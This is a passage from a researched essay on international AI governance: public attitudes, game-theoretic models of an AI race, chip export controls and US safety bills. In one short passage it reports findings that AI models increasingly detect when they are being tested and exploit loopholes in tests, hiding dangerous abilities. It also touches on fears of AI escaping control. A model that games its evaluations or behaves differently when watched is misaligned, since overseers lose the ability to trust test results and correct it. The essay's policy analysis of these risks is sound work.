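The sample was also far from representative. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) notes that among players who filled in the optional survey, most were under 30 and men outnumbered women. *Machine Ethics* also objects that ethics does not consist of imitating the majority. That is a good reason not to use the results as a rulebook, but the experiment is still useful evidence that people in different countries weigh the same considerations differently.

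### Worry, excitement and trust

Surveys about AI itself are more relevant here. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on Pew Research Center surveys in 25 countries in the first half of 2025. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States and two separate groups of several thousand Americans. Across the countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited ranged from 50% in the United States and Italy to 16% in South Korea.

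Pew also asked whether people trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. The median share who did was 55% for people's own country, 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. These answers partly reflect general opinions of each power. Indonesians and South Africans, for example, view China more favourably than the United States and also trust it more to regulate AI. A government that wanted to accept Chinese or American safety approvals as equivalent to its own would therefore often have to persuade a sceptical public. Pew did not survey people in China.

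The polling company Ipsos (2026) did include China in its AI Monitor, an online survey of 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April 2026. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement in five of those countries.

| Country | AI products make me excited | AI products make me nervous | AI will improve my country's economy | Products should disclose their use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
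| China | 83 | 40 | 77 | 86 |
| India | 79 | 63 | 65 | 83 |
| Japan | 47 | 31 | 24 | 68 |
| United States | 33 | 64 | 24 | 82 |
| Great Britain | 29 | 62 | 18 | 85 |

China and the United States differ by 50 points on excitement about AI but by only four on disclosure. People who feel very differently about a technology can evidently want the same rule for it, although labelling AI products is easy to support and much less burdensome than delaying a release.

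The gap in excitement also comes partly from different beliefs about facts. Chinese respondents were about three times as likely as Americans to expect AI to improve their economy, and both groups could be right, since AI might help one economy more than the other. Two people with the same values can answer a question about excitement differently if one expects larger benefits.

National figures can change a lot with the question asked and the people sampled. In India, 19% told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, while 63% told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous. Ipsos asked about nervousness and excitement separately, so many Indians could report both. Its samples in India and China were also more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. Pew interviewed a nationally representative sample in India face to face and found that only 14% had heard a lot about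 AI.

Neither survey shows what governments want. The US government rejects global regulation even though Americans are among the most worried people in both surveys. Chinese respondents are the most excited in the Ipsos survey, but Xi has called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Governments may also deliberately depart from public opinion. In 2017 a German ethics commission said that self-driving cars must not choose between people by age, although most Moral Machine players wanted to spare the young.

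The questions are also a poor match for what governments negotiate. Pew asked about AI in daily life and Ipsos about "products and services", and neither asked how long a company should have to hold back an untested frontier model. Nor did they ask how much growth people would give up for safety, which a government needs to know to set C/H. A survey can suggest which rules would be popular, but a government also answers to its companies, armed forces and allies.

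### Shared words, different readings

Official AI principles from around the world look much more alike than these attitudes. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, examined 84 sets of guidelines from governments, companies and other organisations. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) finds that European, American and Chinese frameworks all give some weight to transparency, accountability and fairness. If values differed deeply, one might expect some governments to publish principles that others found unacceptable.

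The convergence that Jobin and colleagues found across 84 documents is evidence of agreement on words and perhaps on aims, but mostly among rich democracies. The United States and Britain produced more than a third of the documents. None of those listed came from China, and African and South American countries appeared only through international bodies.

Jobin and colleagues also found that the documents interpreted the principles differently. In some, transparency meant publishing source code, while in others it meant explaining decisions in plain language or admitting a system's limitations. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, whereas companies more often proposed technical fixes. Some of the principles have since moved from voluntary guidelines into legislation, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that none of the legal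 sources it compares specifies a criterion of fairness. A lender could comply with a general duty of fairness by approving equal shares of men and women or by requiring the same credit score of everyone, and different people can get loans under the two policies.

In Chinese, the word *anquan* covers both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, argues that this leads engineers to confuse the harm a system does to its surroundings with the harm attackers do to the system. Zhao wants technical writers to use a separate word, *anbao*, for security. The article is about engineering, but the same ambiguity could affect diplomatic texts. An American delegation might think a promise to cooperate on "AI safety" is about models that escape control, while a Chinese delegation might think it also covers protection against foreign hackers. Diplomats can avoid this by defining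 their terms, but they have mostly not done so.

English speakers also disagree about what "safety" means. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm when nobody is attacking or abusing the system. By that definition, a terrorist using a model to design a pathogen is a security problem. The *International AI Safety Report* counts the same case as a safety risk. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

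### Two attempts to agree on the facts

Governments have supported two scientific assessments that might narrow the factual disputes. One is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. The writers send early drafts to specialists, then a fuller draft to government-nominated experts, senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. They consider the comments but have full discretion over the text, so governments cannot veto findings but also do not have to defend them as their own.

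China's participation is important because Chinese officials cannot easily dismiss the report as purely Western. The report does not list the United States among the countries that nominated experts, so it lacks the American government's backing. It still draws on American evidence and expertise, because many of its writers work at American universities and its reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

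British and Indian ministers wrote forewords, which comes closer to an endorsement, but they drew different lessons from the same evidence. The British minister, Kanishka Narayan, presented shared understanding as a way to build trust and speed up adoption. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied safety to inclusion and called for fair access to computing power and data. Neither minister disputed any of the science in his foreword, so they differ mostly in their priorities.

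The other assessment comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by a large majority, over American objections. In its first report, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings. The panel presented its findings to governments at the Geneva dialogue in July. It has a broader political mandate than the *International AI Safety Report*, but the two assessments are not fully independent, since Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

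Experts still disagree about several things that matter for policy, including how fast AI will progress. Bengio and colleagues thought progress until 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI began to speed up AI research. Ten months later, a slowdown looks the least likely of the three, but governments would have much less time to prepare if progress accelerated than if it continued at its recent pace.

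Loss of control divides experts even more sharply. The report's senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI will become more intelligent than people and take over, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread. Both can advise on the report because it describes the evidence without assigning a single probability to catastrophe. Each government must therefore estimate that probability, p, which is the most important number in the licensing calculation.

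Bengio and colleagues warn that testing, which might help settle some disagreements about risk, is becoming less reliable. Models now more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. When a model passes, a government that already doubts the danger can accept the result, while a worried one can suspect that the model hid a dangerous ability.

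These disagreements do not simply follow national borders. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a collection of public statements in which leaders in both China and the United States expressed concern about loss of control. The collection cannot show how common the concern is in either country, but it suggests that a worried official in Beijing may agree more with a worried official in Washington than with some colleagues.

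Better evidence will not remove what the report calls the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Two governments with identical estimates can still choose differently because they may disagree about which mistake is worse.

### Why a vote may not settle it

When people within a country disagree about values, they often vote. Countries could do the same, but a majority vote may not produce a stable winner. Suppose three equal-sized blocs must choose between licensing (L), where developers need permission to release a model; disclosure (D), where they only have to publish their test results; and no rule (N).

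| Bloc | Ranking | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L, D, N | It fears accidents and wants the strictest rule it can get |
| 2 | D, N, L | It wants information but thinks licences would protect big companies from competition |
| 3 | N, L, D | It wants no rule, but would rather show test results to an official than publish them |

Blocs 1 and 3 prefer licensing to disclosure, blocs 1 and 2 prefer disclosure to having no rule, and blocs 2 and 3 prefer having no rule to licensing. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. This is called Condorcet's paradox, after the 18th-century French mathematician who described it. Each bloc's preferences are consistent, and the paradox can arise even if no bloc is wrong about the facts.

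The result then depends on the order of the votes. Suppose the blocs vote between two options and then between the winner and the third. If they start with licensing against disclosure, they end up with no rule. If they start with disclosure against no rule, licensing wins, and if they start with no rule against licensing, disclosure wins. Whoever chairs the meeting could pick the outcome by setting the agenda, and the losers would have good reason to call it arbitrary.

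This cycle arises because bloc 3 ranks disclosure, the middle option in strictness, last. If bloc 3 cared only about strictness, it would rank the options N, D, L, and disclosure would beat both alternatives, so there would be no cycle. Negotiators could try to move disclosure up bloc 3's ranking by letting companies keep sensitive test results confidential. Cycles are more likely when a rule raises several issues at once. AI rules usually do, because they affect safety, trade secrets, competition and military power.

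Even a standard that clearly won might have little effect, because states, unlike voters, can opt out. If disclosure won, bloc 3 could stay out and keep its companies free of any rule, which was its first choice. Those companies might also gain an advantage over competitors in the countries that joined. If bloc 3 hosted most of the leading developers, the majority's rule would miss most of the models it was meant to cover.

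## Rival interests and the temptation to race

Two governments could share the same values and the same estimate of every risk and still fail to agree on a safety rule, because each might put the safety and prosperity of its own people first. A rule that slows down both countries' developers can look like a loss to a government that thinks its own developers would otherwise have won. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps distinguish several different situations that get called an "AI race".

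### Three games

In the first two games, countries A and B each decide whether to let their developers race or to restrain them, for instance by making them finish safety tests before a release. Neither knows what the other will do. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are illustrative, and for most purposes only their order matters.

The first game is the prisoner's dilemma.

| | B restrains | B races |
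|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained. A promise to restrain would not help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

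Shared values would solve this problem only if each government cared as much about the other country as about its own, and few do. Such a government would compare the two countries' combined payoffs, which are 6 if both restrain themselves, 4 if one races and 2 if both race, so it would choose restraint whatever the other country did.

In the assurance game, also known as a trust dilemma, racing alone is less attractive than restraining together.

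| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this game, each country does best by matching the other's choice. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, outcomes where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Let q be the probability A assigns to B restraining. Restraining is worth 4q to A on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Restraining is better for A when 4q > q + 2, so A must be more than two-thirds confident that B will restrain. If A thinks B is equally likely to restrain or race, A will race, even though both countries prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome.

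That threshold depends on the payoffs. If a country that held back alone got 1 instead of 0, holding back would make sense whenever the other country seemed more likely than not to do the same. Anything that reduces what a country loses by holding back alone therefore makes agreement easier.

The third game is a choice between two standards, such as two formats for reporting test results.

| | B adopts standard 1 | B adopts standard 2 |
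|---|---|---|
| **A adopts standard 1** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts standard 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Country A prefers standard 1 and country B prefers standard 2, but both would rather use the other's standard than have two incompatible ones. The negotiations could be long and bitter, but once the countries agree on a standard, neither has a reason to cheat, because a country that abandoned it would see its payoff drop to 0.

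### A catastrophe that both countries share

The prisoner's dilemma above leaves out the possibility that racing causes a disaster that hits both countries. Let C be each country's expected loss from such a disaster, calculated as probability times harm, like p × H in the licensing calculation. The result depends on whether a second racer increases the danger.

| | Any racing brings the same loss C | Each racer adds a further C |
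|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B restrains | 4 − C, −C | 4 − C, −C |
| Both race | 1 − C, 1 − C | 1 − 2C, 1 − 2C |

In the middle column, if B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 − C by racing, so A should restrain if C is above 1. If B races, A faces the danger either way, so it gets −C by restraining and 1 − C by racing, and should race however large C is. A value of C above 1 therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

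In this game, A needs less trust in B as the danger grows, but always needs some. Restraining is worth 3q − C(1 − q) to A, and racing is worth 3q + 1 − C, so restraining is better when q is above 1/C. If C is 2, A must think B more likely than not to restrain. If C is 10, A need only think the chance that B restrains is above 10%.

In the right-hand column, where B races, A's restraint still reduces the danger. A gets −C by restraining itself and 1 − 2C by racing, so restraint is better if C is above 1. As before, the same is true if B restrains itself. Above that threshold, each country should therefore restrain itself whatever the other does, and neither needs to trust the other.

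Which column is more realistic depends on the kind of disaster. If the main danger is that somebody builds a system nobody can control, one racer may be enough to cause it, and a second adds little risk. If the main danger is that criminals steal a dangerous model or that an agent escapes during testing, every additional careless developer adds another chance of disaster. The danger is probably a mixture of the two.

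Beliefs about risk therefore determine which game the countries are playing. Suppose A puts C at 0.5 and B puts it at 5. A thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and races. If B believes that one racer is enough to create the full danger, it will race too, because holding back would not reduce the danger. If B believes that each racer adds to the danger, it will hold back and leave A with the lead. But if both put C at 5 and thought each racer added to the danger, both would hold back without a treaty. This is a good argument for joint scientific assessments, although a government may suspect that a rival is exaggerating C to get it to slow down.

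Researchers disagree about which game describes the real race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) in which the winner takes nearly the whole prize. In the model, each country bears the cost of a catastrophe whether or not it races, so the cost cancels out of its decision and even a huge one does not deter it. The paper calls the conditions under which countries race despite an expected loss the "suicide region". The middle column shows the same effect on a small scale. If C is 3 and both countries race, each gets −2, but a country that stopped alone would get −3.

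*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues, more hopefully, that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that countries face a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is a stable outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for either a race or cooperation. It maps four "strategic worlds" according to the gap in capabilities and the risk of catastrophe. In its model, each country has its own risk threshold, above which pausing is its best response, so a leader and a laggard can respond differently to the same danger.

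Companies face similar incentives. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a race between AI companies. The only equilibrium is safe development when the risk is high enough and unsafe development when it is low enough. In between, both can be equilibria. A regulator that is good at catching unsafe companies can move them from racing to safety. Countries have no regulator above them, so they would have to catch and punish each other.

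### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, extends the prisoner's dilemma to any number of players. He describes AI governance as a "structural tragedy" with five conditions:

- Several independent actors make their own choices.
- Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and those who seek an advantage harm the others.
- Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
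- Everyone would be better off if all restrained than if none did.
- Obstacles stand in the way of enforcing an agreement.

Dasdan proves that when the third and fourth conditions hold in a single round of such a game, the only equilibrium is for everyone to race, which leaves them all worse off than if everyone held back. The proof, which a computer has checked, does not depend on enforcement being difficult. Dasdan only conjectures that this difficulty makes the bad outcome last.

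The third and fourth conditions are also necessary for this result if the players are identical, but not if they differ. In one of Dasdan's examples, the first player would hold back if the second did, but the second prefers to race in either case, so both race. This matters for countries as unequal as the United States and China, because reassuring one of them won't prevent a race if the other wants to race regardless.

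The theorem is certain, but it may not apply to AI. Dasdan argues that racing is plausibly better in all cases, since a lone racer could gain a decisive lead and a country that fell behind could become strategically vulnerable, but he does not claim to have established this. A government that expected to win might also prefer a race to mutual restraint, which would break the fourth condition. Dasdan answers that a catastrophe would harm the winner too, that nobody can be sure of winning, and that a lead may not last.

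The first answer creates a problem for his argument. If a catastrophe is likely and harmful enough to make even the probable winner prefer mutual restraint, it may also make racing alone a bad choice. The third condition would then fail, and the countries would be in an assurance game. Dasdan acknowledges this possibility and notes that one formal model of the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only for some values of its parameters.

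### Technical standards and ethical ones

Technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards in transnational bodies, but governments are much less willing to cooperate on global ethical standards, according to von Ingersleben-Seip's *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (2023). She attributes the difference to which actors belong to an organisation, which issues it works on, and which strategic games its members play. A preliminary empirical analysis supports her explanation.

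Much technical work resembles the choice between two standards, because an engineer whose proposal loses can still sell products that work with everybody else's. Brookings' *Small yards, big tents* describes how bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization rely on voluntary consensus among experts and industry. An ethical standard might instead involve a government giving up a form of surveillance or a weapon that its rival could secretly keep, which is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

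The games may be only part of the explanation. Engineers may also find it easier to agree because they often have similar training and do not have to defend a compromise to voters or generals. Both the people and the subject differ between the cases von Ingersleben-Seip contrasts, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

Rivalry also affects technical bodies. Clingendael's *The strategic reach of technical standards* observes that great powers, notably China, and the largest companies now treat standards as a strategic asset. Chinese technology companies and industrial consortia make decisions in these bodies on behalf of the state. *The Politics of International Standardization* (2025), a doctoral thesis, argues that the apparent neutrality of international standards can hide the politics behind them. This rivalry is compatible with the third game, in which each side has good reason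 to fight for a payoff of 3 but still prefers a payoff of 2 to nothing.

Agreeing on a test for biological risk could involve two of the games. Experts might agree fairly easily on the tasks and the format of the results, because everyone gains from comparable data. Agreeing on the failing score would be much harder, because a strict one could hold back a country's own best model.

### The argument for racing

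President Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads on AI "wins", and claims that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, describes a race in innovation, market share and supply chains. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that safety oversight should be given up to win this race. He thinks the argument fails on its own terms because it depends on three false premises.

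The first premise is that a lead will last. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A shorter lead would reduce the payoff of 4 that a lone racer gets in the prisoner's dilemma, and if that payoff fell below 3, the countries would be in an assurance game. The performance figures are from 2025, and a small gap in test scores can hide a larger gap between unreleased systems. Fast diffusion also gives a leader a reason not to pause alone, because its rival could catch up within months. Even a short lead could be valuable if it let a country use AI to speed up its AI research.

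The second premise is that removing rules speeds up innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty, but much of the research he draws on is about environmental regulation. One review he cites found that these regulations generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is somewhat reassuring, but a rule that delays a frontier model by three months may cost a developer more than cleaner engines cost a carmaker.

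Abiri's most persuasive reply is to the third premise, that speed makes a country more secure. He argues that deregulation makes large-scale disinformation easier in the near term, spreads the ability to make biological weapons in the medium term, and later leads countries to deploy systems they cannot control. Some safety rules protect a country even if no other country adopts them, for example by making its power grid harder to hack. Such rules give a country more to gain from restraining itself alone, so governments have reason to start with them.

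Abiri adds that the argument persists because it suits technology companies and politicians. That may be true, but it does not make the argument wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI also support only half of it. Both say the United States has a national security imperative to protect its lead, but both have called for cooperation with China on safety.

### Chips and supply chains

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced AI chips. The United States already banned sales of the most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that under the new rule, overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran must identify their end users.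 *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the restrictions apply to exports to data centres that provide such companies with "significant volumes" of computing capacity.

The rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get the licences. The rule took effect immediately, without the usual period for public comment. Its stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models.

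The rule is equally consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side seeks a lead whatever the other does, and an assurance game with little trust. Even a government unaware of the risk of AI catastrophe might want to keep advanced chips from a rival's armed forces. The rule is therefore good evidence that the two countries are rivals, but it does little to show which game they are in. Trump and Xi still reached their understanding on military AI the same week.

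Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for both chip restrictions and cooperation. In an essay in September, he wrote that the United States should slow China's progress, but that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation. These positions can be consistent, because the United States risks less by slowing down if China cannot quickly overtake it. But China has less reason to promise restraint if the promise would keep it in second place. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

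The United States has also been organising its suppliers. In mid-November it signed a declaration on AI supply chains in San Francisco with nine other members of Pax Silica, according to PTI's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The State Department lists the others as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026) cites a Financial Times count of nine signatories, which leaves out Singapore.

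The signatories agreed to treat the security of these technologies and the infrastructure behind them as a shared responsibility. Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) points out that they did not adopt a common list of controlled technologies or binding joint export controls on China. None of the State Department's five proposed working groups is specifically about testing models for dangerous capabilities. The declaration reaches the level of aims on the six-level scale, but those aims mostly concern supply. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, though he considers it the best-placed group of its kind.

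Even the members' interests differ. The State Department listed Singapore as a signatory on 15 November, and the Commerce Department listed it as a risky destination a day later. Some EU countries worried that Washington's proposed rules were so broad they could limit Europe's freedom to regulate. China objects to the group as a closed circle, and a 2026 article in the Chinese state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* dismisses the declaration in its title, "A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation".

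### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no company that could win the race. They would still suffer from a shared catastrophe, so the games suggest that they should support restraint most strongly. Yet governments put capacity-building first in the consultations for the UN Global Dialogue.

Other countries depend on AI technology from the two leaders, the United States and China. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. A hospital or ministry can run a downloaded model on its own computers, and a foreign company cannot later switch it off. A safety rule against publishing the weights of powerful models would reduce the danger, but it would also take away this option. A country will support the rule only if it expects the extra safety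 to be worth more than the access it loses.

The November chip rule shows why such countries may distrust calls for restraint. Malaysia, for example, has data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The new licences could cost Malaysia investment and limit its own access to chips, although it is not accused of building a dangerous model. Its government could find it hard to tell whether such a measure is meant to prevent a catastrophe or to preserve an American lead.

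Countries without frontier developers also have little power over the race. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Dasdan quotes, observes that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa. A small country cannot make the United States or China slow down, but it may be able to negotiate for chips, training or cheap models, so it makes sense to ask for those first.

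Some countries are trying to become less dependent by pooling resources. Brazil's national AI plan, for example, supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, according to Chatham House. An African initiative plans to develop models in African languages and price its services in local currencies. These efforts could give the countries enough expertise to judge a safety proposal for themselves, though they will not soon produce a rival to the leading American models. More of these countries would probably support a proposal that came with computing power or training.

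### Where the games mislead

The games treat each country as one player with fixed preferences, but the American government is divided over chips. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports disagreement within the administration about sales abroad. Earlier in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the subject in the White House Situation Room. Chip makers want to sell more, while many members of Congress want tighter controls. To estimate q, the chance that the United States will restrain itself, China has to guess which of these groups will prevail and whether the next president will keep the bargain.

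The games above also last for one round, whereas governments deal with each other for decades. Dasdan gives an exact condition for restraint to survive when countries threaten to race forever after they detect a violation. Let G be the one-round gain from racing alone, v the advantage of mutual restraint over mutual racing, ψ the chance of detecting a violation, and δ how much a country values the next round compared with this one, from 0 to 1. Restraint holds if

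(1 − δ) × G ≤ δ × ψ × v.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, G is 1 and v is 2. If detection is certain, restraint holds as long as δ is at least one-third. If each violation has only a 10% chance of detection, δ must be at least five-sixths. Patient governments can therefore escape the dilemma, especially if they are good at detecting each other's violations. The calculation assumes no false alarms and that there will be a next round, which may not be true if the winner gains a permanent advantage.

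The race may also be partly a self-fulfilling belief. Suppose both countries are in the assurance game and each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will show restraint. That is below the two-thirds threshold, so both race, and each concludes that it was right to be suspicious. Neither learns that the other would have preferred to show restraint. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that speeds up to be safe may create the rival it feared. Abiri cites at least half a dozen works that challenge the race narrative, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction*.

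This objection is strong, but it does not mean that governments can end the race by talking about it differently. Chinese companies really are trying to catch up with American ones, which are trying to stay ahead. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, a country that plans to race still gains if its rival holds back, so it has reason to say that it will hold back too. A sincere government can make its words more credible by doing something that a government set on racing would avoid, such as delaying the release of its developers' best model.

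## Disagreement within countries

A government may sincerely want to restrain its developers but be unable to promise it, because its legislature, companies or provinces can refuse to go along. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this problem as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A leader bargains with foreign governments, but also needs approval from whoever has to pass the deal at home or carry it out, which can mean legislators, ministries, industries or voters. Putnam called the deals that would win this approval a country's "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

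### How one faction can sink a deal

Suppose countries A and B are negotiating how many days government testers should have with a frontier model before its release. A's government and legislature would accept anything from 20 to 60 days, and B's would accept 40 to 90. Then an election in A gives a faction that wants a short wait control of a committee that must approve any bill before it can pass.

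| The longest wait A's faction accepts | A's range | B's range | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faction has no veto | 20–60 days | 40–90 days | 40–60 days |
| 45 days | 20–45 days | 40–90 days | 40–45 days |
| 30 days | 20–30 days | 40–90 days | None |

If the faction will accept at most 30 days, no agreement is possible, even if A's president and most of its voters still want one. A limit of 45 days may help A's negotiator, who can truthfully tell B that nothing longer will pass. This gives negotiators a reason to exaggerate opposition at home, so foreign governments have reason to doubt them.

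Domestic division can also make a deal possible. Putnam's main example was the 1978 summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to the world level. In each country, a minority already wanted what the other governments were asking for, and the summit helped that minority win. Foreign pressure might help an American official who favours mandatory testing in the same way, although a request from China could just as easily discredit the idea.

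### Who makes the rules in the United States

Americans disagree about how strict AI rules should be and whether the federal government or the states should write them. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later told officials to undo policies that held back American leadership in AI. Congress had never written Biden's requirement into law, so Trump could end it without a vote in Congress.

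Republicans in Congress then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The White House has continued to argue that federal law should override state AI laws. According to Biometric Update, its legislative framework would bar states from regulating AI development on the grounds that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers.

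In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that the announcement led Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had favoured stronger oversight, to work with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had backed the moratorium. In early June they published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost developers up to $1 million a day. In exchange, the law would override state laws "specifically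 regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

Safety groups objected to the bill's preemption of state rules, and the sponsors rewrote it. They introduced the new version as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with two more members from each party (Representative Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to Representative Trahan's office, the act would override state rules only on the catastrophic risks it covers. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticised the June draft, now supports the bill.

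In September, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would go further. It would require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the negotiators were still arguing over who would run the tests. By the end of the month, the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

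In November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress, and AI became an issue in the contest to lead the party in the Senate. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer, proposed mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for the risks they create and a joint congressional committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Senator John Hickenlooper asked both candidates for a "day-one plan" in a letter published by his office (2026). He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human control.

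These are plans for next year. Congress has not passed any of this year's three main proposals, and any bill it has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

| Proposal | Main duty or power | Effect on state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Published risk frameworks and outside audits | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft; the sponsors introduced a revised frontier-model section as the FRONTIER Act |
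| FRONTIER Act (July) | Risk frameworks, audits and incident reports | Overrides rules on catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House |
| Senate draft (September) | A duty to prevent catastrophes; government power to block a release | Overrides state AI laws | Never introduced; talks stalled in September |

The Democrats' victory doesn't stop Republicans from blocking bills. Hickenlooper thought his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so even then the Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. Trump could still veto a bill that passed, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

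### One rule or many

The best argument for a federal law is that only the federal government could run a demanding safety regime. Bullock reasons that AI may pose extremely serious national security risks within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the federal government will have to regulate it, because it has far more money and expertise than any state. Agencies cannot build the necessary skills in a few months, so he wants them to start now. The June draft would have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, and turned it into something close to a regulator.

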